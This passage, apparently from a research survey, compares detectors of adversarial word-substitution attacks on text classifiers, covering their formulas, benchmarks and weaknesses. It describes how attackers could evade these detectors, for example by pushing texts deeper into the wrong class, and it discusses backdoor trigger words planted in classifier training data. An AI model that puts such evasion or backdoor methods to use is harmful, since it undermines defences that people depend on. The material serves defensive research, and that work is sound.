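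Zhu and colleagues object to any method that ranks words by importance, because the attacker chose words for their effect on the true label, while the defender sees only the wrong label and has to rank words for that one. This may be less of a problem than it seems, because the substitutes are often the words that support the wrong label. On Yelp reviews with up to six altered words, Tuck and Verma's gradient ranking placed more than 80% of the altered words in the top 20.

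### Why random words show the same effect

On average, masking a word moved the vector of an attacked text 1.89 times as far as that of a clean one. When GPS chose the words by gradient, the mean distance was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones, a ratio of 1.93. Choosing them at random gave a similar ratio of 1.88, with distances of 0.026 and 0.013, but made the detector about 10 to 12 points less accurate.

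The similar ratios suggest that an attack makes the whole text less stable, as with "absolutely" in the WDR example. Twenty random words are less than a tenth of an average IMDb review, so the attack will usually have left most of them unchanged. Using random words, GPS still detected TextFooler attacks on RoBERTa with 84.6% accuracy on IMDb, compared with 77.5% on the much shorter AG News texts.

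A ratio of averages is also weak evidence about individual texts. If clean texts vary widely in how far their vectors move, many will overlap with attacked texts even though the averages differ by a factor of two. Attacked texts were more sensitive in 88.9% of the experiments, not all of them.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the random version also gives every chosen word an importance of 1, so the BiLSTM loses the gradient scores as well as the better choice of words. Tuck and Verma do not test the two effects separately. A version that masked random words but kept their real gradient scores would show how much the ranking itself contributes.

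Some evidence suggests that the ranking matters. Tuck and Verma compared four ways of choosing words and measured how highly each ranked the altered ones. Higher rankings were associated with higher accuracy on AG News (a rank correlation of 0.90) and Yelp (0.72). On IMDb the correlation was only 0.26 and not statistically significant, which again suggests instability across the whole text.

### TextShield

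The gradient scores can also be used for detection without any masking. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes four versions of word importance, all from signals passed backwards through the victim. One is the plain gradient, and another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path from an empty embedding to the real one. Each set of scores goes into its own LSTM, a recurrent network, and a small final network combines the four results. If the detector flags a text, TextShield replaces its most important words with common synonyms and runs the victim again to get a new label.

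Shen and colleagues trained the detector on 2,000 attacked texts per label and an equal number of clean ones, always leaving out the attack they would test it on. Its F1 was between 89.9% and 97.5% across four attacks and three datasets, on average 3.7 points above the best earlier detector. However, they took the results for WDR and FGWS from earlier papers, so the detectors were not tested on the same texts.

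Tuck and Verma's results for TextShield are lower, especially on IMDb, where its accuracy averaged 79%. They could not find official code, so they rebuilt it from the published description. The description specifies a limit of 128 input tokens, which cuts off much of an average IMDb review, possibly including some of the altered words. But Shen and colleagues used the same limit and still reported an F1 of at least 91.8% on IMDb, so the limit alone does not explain the gap.

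### What each detector requires

The table gives the number of times each detector runs the victim on a 215-word review, including the run that gives the original label:

| Detector | Runs of the victim | Access to the victim | Attacked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 216 | probabilities | for training |
| MLMD | 646 | labels | for the threshold |
| GradMLMD | 196 | labels and gradients | for the threshold |
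| GPS | 21 | internal vectors and gradients | for training |
| TextShield | 1, plus several gradient computations | gradients | for training |

GPS can work with even fewer runs. Against BERT-Attack on RoBERTa, masking five words gave an F1 within 0.015 of the result for 50. Tuck and Verma suggest that an owner with only black-box access to the victim model could take the gradients from a substitute model. But GPS also needs the victim's internal vectors, so the owner would need a substitute for those as well. Zhu and colleagues' RTD-Guard needs two queries and no gradients, but it uses a separate pretrained model to find suspicious words.

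### Free of the vocabulary but not of the victim

A discriminator that reads words has to learn which ones look out of place in film reviews, and may have to learn again for news. WDR's discriminator receives only a sorted list of numbers. "Tough" in a film review and "atomic" in a headline can produce similar lists if the victim's label depends on both words in the same way. The list also works for any number of labels, because it compares the predicted label only with the highest-scoring alternative. Reactions are therefore more likely than words to carry over to a new subject. WDR and GPS worked on many unfamiliar datasets and attacks, but clearly failed on some.

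The scores still come from a particular victim classifier, and another classifier may react differently. Doubling all of a classifier's logits would leave every label unchanged but double every WDR score, so a discriminator trained on the old scores could make mistakes. MLMD's score would stay the same because it counts labels.

A detector's accuracy can depend on the victim model. GradMask, an earlier detector, masks several important words at once and measures the fall in the victim's confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that it detected PWWS attacks on AG News with 95.3% accuracy when the victim was BERT, but only 80.6% when the victim was a convolutional network. They attribute the difference to the convolutional network's more moderate confidence, which leaves less room for a visible fall. MLMD was about 96% accurate with both victims.

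These detectors therefore still depend indirectly on the victim's training data, because the reviews it was trained on shaped how it reacts to "tough". An owner who has lost those reviews but kept the classifier can still measure its reactions, and needs only some clean text from the task and an attack program to train WDR. If the owner retrains the classifier, they have to check the detector again.

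These detectors also work better when attacked texts lie close to the boundary between two labels. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason TextFooler is relatively easy to detect. An attacker could keep replacing words until no single word decides the label, and the stronger attacks built by Yoo and colleagues may already do this. Mosca and colleagues expect attacks that no longer rely on a few decisive words, and leave tests against informed attackers to future work. Zhang and colleagues argue that MLMD would be hard to evade because its language model has learned only normal text, but they did not try to evade it.

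## Likelihood scores and what a discriminator estimates

MLMD relies on a language model trained only on ordinary text, while DISP and the whole-text discriminators are trained on both clean and attacked examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text has been attacked depends partly on how likely that text is among attacked texts, which a detector trained only on clean text has no data to estimate.

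### The ideal output for one word

Suppose a discriminator has to judge a word w, and let c be the rest of the text. Three quantities determine the probability that an attacker inserted w:

- π, the prior probability that an attacker replaced the word at this position;
- a(w | c), the probability that the attack would choose w for this position;
- q(w | c), the probability that w would stand there in clean text.

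By Bayes' rule, the odds of a replacement are

P(replaced | w, c) / P(unaltered | w, c) = [π / (1 − π)] × [a(w | c) / q(w | c)]

The fraction a/q is the likelihood ratio. In an invented example, an attacker replaces one word in ten of a film review, so the prior odds of substitution are 1 to 9. At some position, the attack would insert "fragrant" with probability a = 0.05, and a reviewer would write it with probability q = 0.002. The likelihood ratio is 25, so the odds that the word was substituted are 25 to 9, or a probability of 74%. In perfume reviews, where "fragrant" is common, q might be 0.02. The ratio is then 2.5 and the probability 22%, although the attacker's behavior hasn't changed. A discriminator that applied its film-review estimate to perfume reviews would raise a false alarm.

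A discriminator like DISP learns to output a probability p that minimises cross-entropy, without computing a and q separately. If a share η of the training cases with this word and context are replacements, the average loss is −η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = η. With enough examples, a flexible model therefore comes close to the probability in Bayes' rule. The difference between DISP's two scores for a word, yᵢ(1) − yᵢ(0), estimates the log odds, which equal the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio.

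The prior comes from the proportion of altered words in the training data. If attackers in practice alter one word in a thousand, the odds that "fragrant" in a film review is a substitution are 25 to 999, a probability of 2.4%. The discriminator's owner can correct for this by moving the threshold if they know roughly how common attacks are. A change in a or q is harder to correct because it affects each word differently.

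The victim classifier's training set matters to both distributions. Another sample of clean text from the same source could do as well for q, but the training set matters to a because the attack keeps words that fool this particular victim. Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, retrained a BERT classifier for IMDb with a different random seed. The new classifier correctly labelled 70.0% of the altered reviews that had fooled the old one in a version of the genetic attack. Many substitutions evidently work against one version of a classifier but not against another trained for the same task.

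### What word counts and perplexity leave out

FGWS starts from word counts, which replace q(w | c) with q(w), the word's overall frequency, and so leave out the context. A substitute can also be much rarer than the original word but still common. For example, an attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific". In a list of English word frequencies that Liu and colleagues consulted, "horrific" is about an eighth as common as "terrible" but still occurs a million times, more often than many words in clean text, so no single cut-off separates substitutes from ordinary words.

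Perplexity takes the context into account but uses only q, which amounts to assuming that an attack is equally likely to insert any word. Suppose a surname in a film review has a clean probability of 0.00001. An attack that looks for synonyms would hardly ever insert a surname, so a might be 0.000001. The likelihood ratio is then 0.1, and with the earlier prior the probability of a replacement is 1.1%. Judged by perplexity, the surname would still look far more suspicious than "fragrant", because it is 200 times less probable in clean text.

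A trained discriminator estimates the whole ratio between a, the probability that an attack inserts a given word, and q, the probability of that word in clean text. It can therefore learn that attacks seldom insert surnames. However, its estimate holds only for the attacks and clean text in its training examples, because a new attack changes a and a new subject changes q.

### The perplexity of a whole text

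The likelihood ratio Λ of a whole text is its probability among attacked texts divided by its probability among clean texts. If both probabilities are known exactly, flagging texts whose Λ is above a threshold catches at least as many attacks as any other test with the same false positive rate. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, log Λ is a sum with one term per word.

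The detector in *TANGO* (2026), a method for watermarking text from language models, uses the same sum. The watermark multiplies the probabilities of certain words by a known factor, so the clean probabilities cancel out of the ratio, and under a few approximations the detector only has to count matches. Detecting adversarial substitutions is harder because the classifier's owner has no such formula for the attacker's choices.

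A perplexity detector leaves out the attacker's side altogether. GPT-2 predicts each token from those before it, and the perplexity of a text with n tokens is

PPL(x) = exp[−(1/n) Σᵢ log q(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)]

The detector flags texts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, and it needs data from the task only to set that threshold.

Dividing by n is important. Liu and colleagues tested a language model score that simply multiplied the word probabilities, and its accuracy was 49.7% on IMDb and 47.1% on MultiNLI, where guessing would give 50%. They point out that every additional word lowers the product, so the score largely measures length.

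Averaging removes this problem but weakens the signal. Suppose each substitute is 150 times less probable than the word it replaced. One substitute raises the perplexity of a 19-word sentence by 30%, but five raise the perplexity of a 262-word review by only 10%. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, perplexity had an AUC of 71.3% for an attack that misspells words in AG News items, which have a median length of 44 words. On the longer IMDb reviews, its AUC was 55.0%, hardly better than guessing.

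Clean texts also differ widely in perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples scored by GPT-2:

| Sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| This film is good | 137 |
| This film is bad | 237 |
| This film is goodd | 1,045 |

The second sentence has the opposite meaning but is just as fluent, while a harmless typing error multiplies the perplexity by almost eight. In the same work, AG News texts that BAE had altered had a perplexity of 78, lower than that of "This film is good", so a threshold that suits one kind of text can be useless for another.

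### Why fluent replacements defeat perplexity

BAE uses BERT to generate its substitute words, so they tend to be probable in their context. Zhu and colleagues tested perplexity as a detector in 2026, at a false positive rate of 10%. It detected 69.5% of TextFooler's attacks on AG News and 23.0% of BAE's. It detected 13.9% of TF-adj's attacks on Yelp, slightly more than the 10% that random flagging would catch.

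A detector could still expose a fluent attack by using the likelihood ratio. An attacker might draw substitutes from the clean distribution q and keep only those that flip the victim's label. If 2% of draws at a given position flip the label, each label-flipping word is 50 times as probable under the attack as in clean text, giving a likelihood ratio of 50, and all other words have probability zero. A language model alone cannot distinguish the substitute from a clean word, because it estimates only the word's probability in clean text.

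To find this ratio, the defender has to know how the victim model would classify the text with other words in the same place. If the victim has two labels, the defender can fill that place with plausible words and count how often the label stays the same. If it stays the same 2% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.02, or 50. MLMD, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, does essentially this. Real attacks are more complicated, but the example shows why access to the victim can matter more than a better language model.

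### Robust Density Estimation

Yoo and colleagues also model only clean text, but they do so with the victim's internal features instead of its words. Their detector, Robust Density Estimation (RDE), works as follows:

1. It runs the victim on 8,000 of its training texts and records the 768 numbers that the final layer receives for each text.
2. It reduces each list to 100 numbers with kernel PCA.
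3. For each class k, it fits a Gaussian distribution with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ.
4. For a new text, it computes the reduced features z and their density under the Gaussian for the label that the victim predicts. It flags the text if the density is low.

The density is

p(z | k) ∝ |Σₖ|^(−1/2) exp[−½ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)]

The product (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far z lies from the class mean relative to the usual spread in each direction. If a single feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, a text with value 4 is four standard deviations from the mean. Its squared distance is 16, and the density there is e⁻⁸ (about 0.03%) of the density at the mean.

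The simplest approach, used by an earlier detector for images, is to take the ordinary mean and covariance of all the features. With 768 features, the covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, and many of the features are redundant. Yoo and colleagues found directions in which the variance was only about 10⁻¹². The squared distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of 0.001 in one of these directions adds a million to it. In a simulation with 16,384 samples from a perfect Gaussian, the relative error in the estimated mean was still around 0.001.

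Kernel PCA reduces the problem by keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. Ordinary PCA finds straight directions, whereas kernel PCA can also follow curved patterns because it works with similarities between texts. RDE uses

K(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2s²)

where s sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Each of the 100 new numbers is a weighted sum of the text's similarities to the sampled training texts. The detector therefore has to keep the features of those texts for as long as it is in use, and a stored mean and covariance would not be enough.

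Unusual training texts can still distort the Gaussian. RDE handles them with a method called the minimum covariance determinant. It looks for the h texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which means the texts form a compact cluster, and computes the mean and covariance from those alone. By default h is (N + P + 1)/2, where N is the number of texts in the class and P the number of features. For 4,000 texts and 100 features, RDE keeps 2,050 texts. Fitting the whole detector takes about 25 seconds.

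A low density is weaker evidence than a high likelihood ratio, because it depends on how the features are expressed. Stretching part of the feature space lowers the density there and can change which texts look most unusual, but it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged because it multiplies the clean and attacked densities by the same factor. RDE has no model of attacked text, so it works only if attacked texts lie where clean ones are rare. Measuring density in the victim model's features makes sense, since a successful attack has to move the text out of one class and usually stops soon after the text enters another.

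### The benchmark and its results

To test RDE, Yoo and colleagues built a benchmark from four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj), four datasets and four victim models. They generated the attacked texts with TextAttack so that other researchers could reuse them. In the main test, the attacked and clean texts come from separate halves of a sample, so no clean text appears with its altered copy. The clean texts include some that the victim model misclassifies.

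The main experiments use BERT and RoBERTa, which gives 30 combinations after leaving out TF-adj on SST-2. RDE had the best AUC in 29 of them. In the exception, PWWS on SST-2 with BERT, FGWS led by 86.7% to 86.6%. The next table gives the shares of attacks on BERT caught at a false positive rate of 10%. "Gaussian" is the simple version with all 768 features:

| Dataset | TextFooler, perplexity | TextFooler, Gaussian | TextFooler, RDE | BAE, perplexity | BAE, Gaussian | BAE, RDE |
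|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 48.7% | 86.3% | 96.6% | 27.0% | 81.8% | 93.8% |
| AG News | 75.7% | 77.8% | 95.8% | 31.2% | 72.7% | 96.6% |
| Yelp | 40.2% | 41.3% | 97.9% | 16.3% | 42.3% | 97.1% |
| SST-2 | 31.7% | 33.3% | 66.1% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 48.0% |

On the three datasets with longer texts, RDE detected BAE's fluent substitutions about as well as TextFooler's. It did much worse on SST-2, where it missed half of BAE's attacks. Yoo and colleagues suggest that SST-2's short sentences are the reason.

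RDE's lead over FGWS is smaller than its AUC suggests. AUC weights all false positive rates equally, including very high ones that few owners would choose. At a false positive rate of 10%, FGWS caught more attacks than RDE in five of the 30 combinations, all with PWWS. On SST-2 with BERT, for example, FGWS caught 79.9% and RDE caught 54.3%. Unlike FGWS, however, RDE used the same settings for every attack.

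Kernel PCA accounts for most of the improvement over the simple Gaussian on IMDb. The simple Gaussian caught 75.7% of PWWS attacks, compared with 77.9% for ordinary PCA and 86.9% for kernel PCA. Adding the robust covariance to kernel PCA raised this to 87.8%. The robust covariance helped more on SST-2, where it raised detection of PWWS from 46.6% to 54.3%, but it slightly worsened the result for TextFooler on AG News.

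The simple Gaussian's performance also varies widely with the victim model. For TextFooler attacks on Yelp, its AUC was 96.3% when the victim was RoBERTa and 66.5% when it was BERT, while RDE's AUC was above 96% for both. Zhu and colleagues found a similarly low AUC of 65.1% for the Gaussian with BERT.

Their comparison also gives a rough idea of how much a detector gains from training on attacked text. Across three datasets and four attacks on BERT, the AUC averaged 96.5% for WDR, which learns from attacked examples, and 95.7% for RDE, which does not. The gap is small, and training examples may not explain it, because the two detectors use different information from the victim model. RDE was also much faster, taking 64 seconds to process 2,444 AG News texts, compared with 123 for perplexity and 384 for WDR.

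### Attacks that go further, and attacks that fail

RDE relies on attacked texts lying at the edge of a class, so an attacker can counter it by moving them further in. The stronger versions of TextFooler and PWWS that Yoo and colleagues also used against FGWS do this by substituting words until the victim is at least 90% confident in the wrong label. On IMDb, they reduced RDE's AUC from 95.2–98.6% to 92.0–94.7%. Perplexity, like FGWS, did better against these attacks than against the original versions, gaining 2 to 6 points. For the stronger PWWS on RoBERTa, FGWS overtook RDE, with an AUC of 95.3% compared with 92.0%.

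When the attacks had to reach 99% confidence, they evaded RDE, but the texts had more grammatical errors and higher perplexity, and were less similar to the originals. Perplexity could therefore serve as a second check. Yoo and colleagues did not run an attack that directly searched for texts with a high density under RDE, but they expect an attacker with full access could do so easily.

They tested a countermeasure that briefly retrains the victim model on 80 attacked texts so that such texts end up near the boundary between classes. This raised the AUC to between 94.2% and 95.6%, but it requires the owner to have attacked texts and modify the victim, and RDE's main advantage is that it requires neither.

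Attacks that fail to flip the label are a different problem. The benchmark's main test excludes them, and RDE's AUC drops sharply for BAE and TF-adj when they are included. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *CASN*, counted failed attacks in their own tests of RDE. The table sets their AUCs for AG News beside those of Yoo and colleagues:

| Attack | Success rate | AUC, successful attacks only | AUC, failed attacks included |
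|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 81% | 96.9% | 92.3% |
| PWWS | 57% | 95.4% | 85.4% |
| BAE | 14% | 96.9% | 85.0% |
| TF-adj | 5% | 97.5% | 67.0% |

The success rates come from Yoo and colleagues. AUC drops more for attacks that fail more often, as one would expect if failed attacks leave the text in its original class. Other differences between the experiments must also contribute, because the AUC for TextFooler on IMDb fell from 97.7% to 90.1% even though that attack succeeds there 99% of the time.

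Whether an owner should care about failed attacks depends on how the model is used. Failed attacks do not cause errors, but they can still distort a survey of customers' opinions. Bao, Zheng and colleagues point out that an attacker can also learn from failures.

CASN, their own detector, is meant for attacked texts that lie too close to clean ones for a density threshold to separate them. It trains a network to estimate ∇ log p(h), the direction in which the density of clean features rises fastest from a point h. The detector then moves the text's features in small steps:

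hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + (ε/2) ∇ log p(hₜ₋₁) + √ε uₜ

Here ε sets the step size and uₜ is random noise. Features that start in a typical place should stay close to it, while the features of an attacked text should drift further. The detector uses a refined version of this formula, adds up the cosine similarities between the starting point and each later position, and flags texts with an unusual total.

With failed attacks included, CASN's AUC was at least 95.8% in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and dataset. For TF-adj on IMDb, it was 99.7%. This is surprisingly high, because about nine in ten of those attacks failed in the benchmark, and Yoo and colleagues found that some failed attempts were nearly identical to clean texts. A difference in how the experimenters prepared the clean and attacked texts could produce such a result, so the experiment would be worth repeating independently.

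### Distances between representations

A detector can also compare a text with its nearest neighbours, without fitting a distribution. Liu and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One of them, MDRE, measures the distance from a text to the closest training text with the same predicted label. It computes this distance separately with vectors from four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART), and a logistic regression combines the results.

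Their other detector adapts local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from image classification. LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a text. If r₁ to r_k are the distances to its k nearest neighbours in order, the estimate is

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ / r_k)]⁻¹

For points spread evenly over a flat surface, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance, and the estimated dimension is about 2. For points spread evenly through a volume, it is about 3. Attacked texts lie away from the usual clusters, so their estimates should differ from those of clean texts. The detector computes one estimate for each of BERT's 12 layers and uses all 12 as inputs to a logistic regression.

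Unlike RDE, both detectors learn from attacked text. For word substitutions, Liu and colleagues used the genetic attack and obtained these accuracies:

| Detector | IMDb | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| DISP | 77.1% | 61.4% |
| FGWS | 79.6% | 61.3% |
| LID | 84.1% | 58.5% |
| MDRE | 75.6% | 63.2% |

LID performed best on IMDb, but no detector did well on MultiNLI. The clean test texts for MultiNLI came from different kinds of sources than the training texts, and Liu and colleagues believe this hurts detectors that rely on distances to familiar text. This is plausible, since a clean text from a new source can be as far from the training texts as an attacked one. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because DISP does not measure these distances and also did poorly.

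Adding general language models helped MDRE very little. On IMDb, the distance in BERT's vectors alone gave 75.4% accuracy, while the other three models each gave between 59.6% and 68.6% alone. The attack had targeted a BERT classifier, so this fits the idea that an attack leaves the clearest traces in the kind of model it was designed to fool.

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) replaced the Gaussian with halfspace-mass depth. Its detector, LAROUSSE, cuts the victim model's feature space with 10,000 random planes. For each plane, it calculates the share of sampled training texts from the predicted class that lie on the same side as the new text, then averages these shares. A text in the middle of its class has many training texts on its side of most planes, while an outlier has few. The method needs no covariance matrix and makes no assumption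 about the shape of the distribution.

They tested it on nine attacks, some of which misspell words, and three datasets. With BERT as the victim, the averages were:

| Score | AUC | Clean texts flagged when catching 90% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 likelihood | 76.1% | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance, features | 88.8% | 49.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance, logits | 90.1% | 32.3% |
| Halfspace-mass depth, features | 92.0% | 32.1% |

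When set to catch 90% of attacks, even the best detector wrongly flagged about a third of clean texts. The false positive rate also depended heavily on which clean texts were chosen. For two of the attacks on IMDb, it changed by more than 30 points from one random sample to another. The Mahalanobis scores use the ordinary mean and covariance, while RDE uses kernel PCA and a robust covariance, so the comparison does not show that LAROUSSE is better than RDE.

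Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE is harder to attack because it offers no gradients. The lack of gradients would not stop attacks such as TextFooler, which use only a model's output scores. Their results support combining detectors, because GPT-2 had a low average but did better than the Mahalanobis distance on several attacks.

All of these feature-based detectors compare a new text with the victim's training texts. *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (2023) criticises density estimation and LID for this dependence. However, RDE's formulas require only clean texts and a class for each, and the victim's predictions could serve as the classes. An owner who has lost the training reviews but still has full access to the victim could therefore fit RDE to newly collected reviews. These might work better, since a classifier tends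 to separate the texts it was trained on more cleanly than unfamiliar ones. Yoo and colleagues fitted RDE only to training texts, so they did not test this.

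## Discriminators pretrained on general text

RDE and perplexity methods learn only from clean text, so they can't estimate which words an attack is likely to insert. DISP and the whole-text discriminators can, but someone must first create altered texts to train them on. ELECTRA, a language model released in 2020, avoids this step by training its discriminator on general English text in which a second model has replaced words. Anyone can download the trained discriminator and run it on a film review or a news item. RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the discriminator to choose which words to hide from the victim classifier.

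### Replaced token detection

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, call the training task replaced token detection. It has three steps:

1. A program masks some tokens of a text at random, usually 15% of them.
2. A small masked language model, the generator, draws a token for each gap from its predicted probabilities.
3. A larger network, the discriminator, reads the completed text and gives every token a probability of being a replacement.

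Suppose the text is "The actors rescue a dull script" and the program masks "actors" and "dull". If the generator draws "actors" and "good", the discriminator should label "good" as replaced and the other five words as original. "Actors" counts as original because the generator restored it.

Both networks train at the same time. If zₜ is 1 for a replaced token and 0 for an original one, and pₜ is the discriminator's probability of a replacement, the losses are

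L_disc = −Σₜ [zₜ log pₜ + (1 − zₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

L_gen = −Σᵢ log g(xᵢ | masked text)

L = L_gen + 50 · L_disc

The first sum covers all tokens and is the same cross-entropy that DISP uses. The second covers only the masked positions, where g is the generator's probability for the original token xᵢ. The discriminator's loss is usually much smaller, because the discriminator predicts one of two labels while the generator predicts one of 30,000 tokens. Clark and colleagues therefore give the discriminator's loss a weight of 50.

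ELECTRA discards its generator after pretraining and keeps the discriminator. The largest discriminator, ELECTRA-Large, has 335 million parameters and was pretrained on 33 billion tokens of Wikipedia, books, web pages and newswire. It was trained with 25% of the tokens masked, because at 15% the generator restored so many original tokens that few replacements remained.

### How the generator differs from an attacker

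The generator and an attack program both put new words into an existing text, and Zhu and colleagues base RTD-Guard on this similarity. But the generator replaces words at random positions, while TextFooler starts with the words that most influence the victim model. The generator can also insert any word that fits the gap, such as "good" in place of "dull", whereas an attacker wants a word that keeps the meaning but changes the label the victim model assigns.

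Hao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Sample Replacements for ELECTRA Pre-Training*, point out that the generator receives no feedback from the discriminator and becomes biased towards the correct tokens. Clark and colleagues tried training a generator to fool the discriminator. It predicted 58% of hidden words correctly, compared with 65% for the ordinary generator. Its proposals also varied less, and the resulting discriminator did worse on language tasks. Even if this had worked, the generator would have learned to fool ELECTRA rather than a sentiment classifier.

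BAE is the common attack most similar to ELECTRA's training, since both take replacement words from a masked language model. TextFooler takes its synonyms from word embeddings, and ELECTRA's generator would seldom propose some of them. Only experiments can show whether the discriminator recognises such words.

### What the score measures

Let q be the probability of a token in clean text, given its context, and g the probability that the generator would put it there. Clark and colleagues derive the output of an ideal discriminator, and the odds of a replacement follow from it:

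P(replaced) / P(original) = g(1 − q) / [q(r + g)]

Here r is the number of unmasked tokens for each masked one, which is 3 if the program masks 25%. For a rare word, q and g are both small, and the odds are close to (1/r) × (g/q). This is the likelihood ratio with the generator in the attacker's place, multiplied by the prior odds. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

| Token | q | g | Probability of a replacement |
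|---|---|---|---|
| "the", where hardly anything else fits | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1% |
| a surname in a film review | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 25% |
| "fragrant" in a film review | 0.002 | 0.01 | 62% |

The surname scores far higher than "the", although the generator proposes it as often as it occurs in clean text. Thousands of surnames would fit the gap, so the discriminator cannot determine whether this one is the original. If the generator matched clean text perfectly, all rare words, including "fragrant", would score 25%. The discriminator learns to recognise replacements because a small generator makes mistakes, such as proposing "fragrant" five times too often. Clark and colleagues got the best results with generators a quarter to half the size of the discriminator.

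They stress that a real discriminator is far from ideal. Still, when they solved the formula for q and used it to predict hidden words, ELECTRA was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for BERT.

This kind of training is closely related to noise-contrastive estimation, in which a model learns the probabilities of real data by learning to tell the data from artificial noise. Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-Training Transformers as Energy-Based Cloze Models*, used it to build a variant of ELECTRA called Electric. If a text has n original tokens and k noise tokens, Electric computes

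P(replaced) = k·g / (n·q̂ + k·g)

Electric's formula already contains the noise probability g, so the model only has to learn q̂, its estimate of q. ELECTRA is not given g and has to learn how q and g compare. A detector based on Electric's q̂ would therefore resemble one based on perplexity, with the advantage of using the context on both sides of each word. ELECTRA's score also reflects what a replacement typically looks like.

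### The score on its own

Zhu and colleagues never test ELECTRA's score as a detector on its own. RTD-Guard uses the score only to rank tokens, then decides whether to raise an alarm based on how the victim model reacts. Three studies of related problems give some idea of how well the score would work alone.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker inserts a trigger word into some of the training texts and changes their labels, so that the trained classifier outputs the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) ran an unmodified ELECTRA on such training sets and recorded the most suspicious token in each text. That token was the trigger in 87% of the altered IMDb and SST-2 texts and in 72% of the altered Yelp texts. These triggers were ordinary words such as "director" inserted in random places, so they should be easier to find than a well-chosen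 synonym.

However, every clean text also has a most suspicious token, so BFClass collects many words that are not triggers, such as "lucia", "rosa" and "emerald". Only 0.3% of the distinct words it collected were triggers on IMDb, and only 4.7% were on SST-2. BFClass removes the false candidates by keeping only words that appear often enough in texts with the same label, which requires the labelled training set.

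Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, used ELECTRA-Large to flag any text with at least one token that it considered replaced. The last row of the table gives the share of unaltered words that ELECTRA would have to flag to produce the false alarms in the first row, if its errors were independent:

| | SST-2 | Tweets | AG News | IMDb |
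|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts flagged | 23.8% | 74.3% | 42.1% | 93.0% |
| Texts with rare trigger words flagged | 86.3% | 88.9% | 83.9% | 96.8% |
| Average length in words | 19 | 24 | 38 | 231 |
| Implied false flags per word | 1.4% | 5.5% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The error rate per word is almost the same for film reviews and news, so length accounts for most of the difference between SST-2 and IMDb. Tweets are hardly longer than SST-2 sentences, but ELECTRA flags about four times as many of their words, probably because of their informal language. Li, Wu and colleagues give the same two explanations, and they use ELECTRA only as a rough first filter.

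The third study concerns altered words rather than inserted ones. Brooks, Haubold and colleagues (2024), in *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek*, pretrained several models on the same 120 million words of Greek. They then searched for copying errors in the works of Michael Psellos, an 11th-century author, which they had left out of the training text. For digitisation errors, ELECTRA's score had an AUC of 75%, compared with 65% for the best BERT-based score. The figures were 71% and 67% for printing errors, and 59% and 57% for errors by scribes.

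Scribes' errors often make sense in context, so they are the closest of the three to a careful word substitution. The test was also unusually hard because Brooks and colleagues had used a BERT model to select suspicious words for an expert to check. Most of the correct words in the test therefore looked odd too, and this selection may have put the BERT scores at a disadvantage.

### RTD-Guard step by step

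RTD-Guard uses ELECTRA's ranking and leaves the decision to the victim:

1. ELECTRA-Large, without any further training, gives each token of the text x a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which gives the text xᵐ.
3. It queries the victim with x and with xᵐ, and records the victim's confidence in c, the label it assigned to x.
4. It computes S = [f(x)_c − f(xᵐ)_c]² and flags the text if S is above 0.09.

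Zhu and colleagues square the confidence shift to emphasise large changes, but this does not affect which texts RTD-Guard can separate. A score threshold of 0.09 flags the same texts as a threshold of 0.3 on the unsquared shift.

One example in the RTD-Guard paper is a news item about an e-mail scam aimed at the chief of a police fraud squad. The victim classifier labels it science and technology with a confidence of 0.97. An attack changes "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the label becomes world news with a confidence of 0.54. ELECTRA ranks "hoax", "battalion" and the first part of "leiter" among the most suspicious tokens, along with an unaltered "chief" elsewhere in the text. When these are masked, the classifier returns to science and technology with a confidence of 0.96. Its confidence in world news therefore falls from 0.54 to at most 0.04, a shift of at least 0.50,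 so S is at least 0.25 and RTD-Guard flags the text.

Suppose masking five tokens in the original item lowers the victim's confidence from 0.97 to 0.90. S is then 0.0049, far below the threshold. RTD-Guard would raise a false alarm only if the confidence fell below 0.67.

RTD-Guard can restore the correct label without finding every substitute. In another published example, an attack changed eleven words of a report on an Olympic cycling race, which changed the victim model's label from sport to science and technology. RTD-Guard masked all or part of five substitutes but left "decorating" (for "medal") and "routing bicycles" (for "road cycling") in place. The victim model still labeled the masked text as sport, with a confidence of 0.98.

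### Results on three datasets

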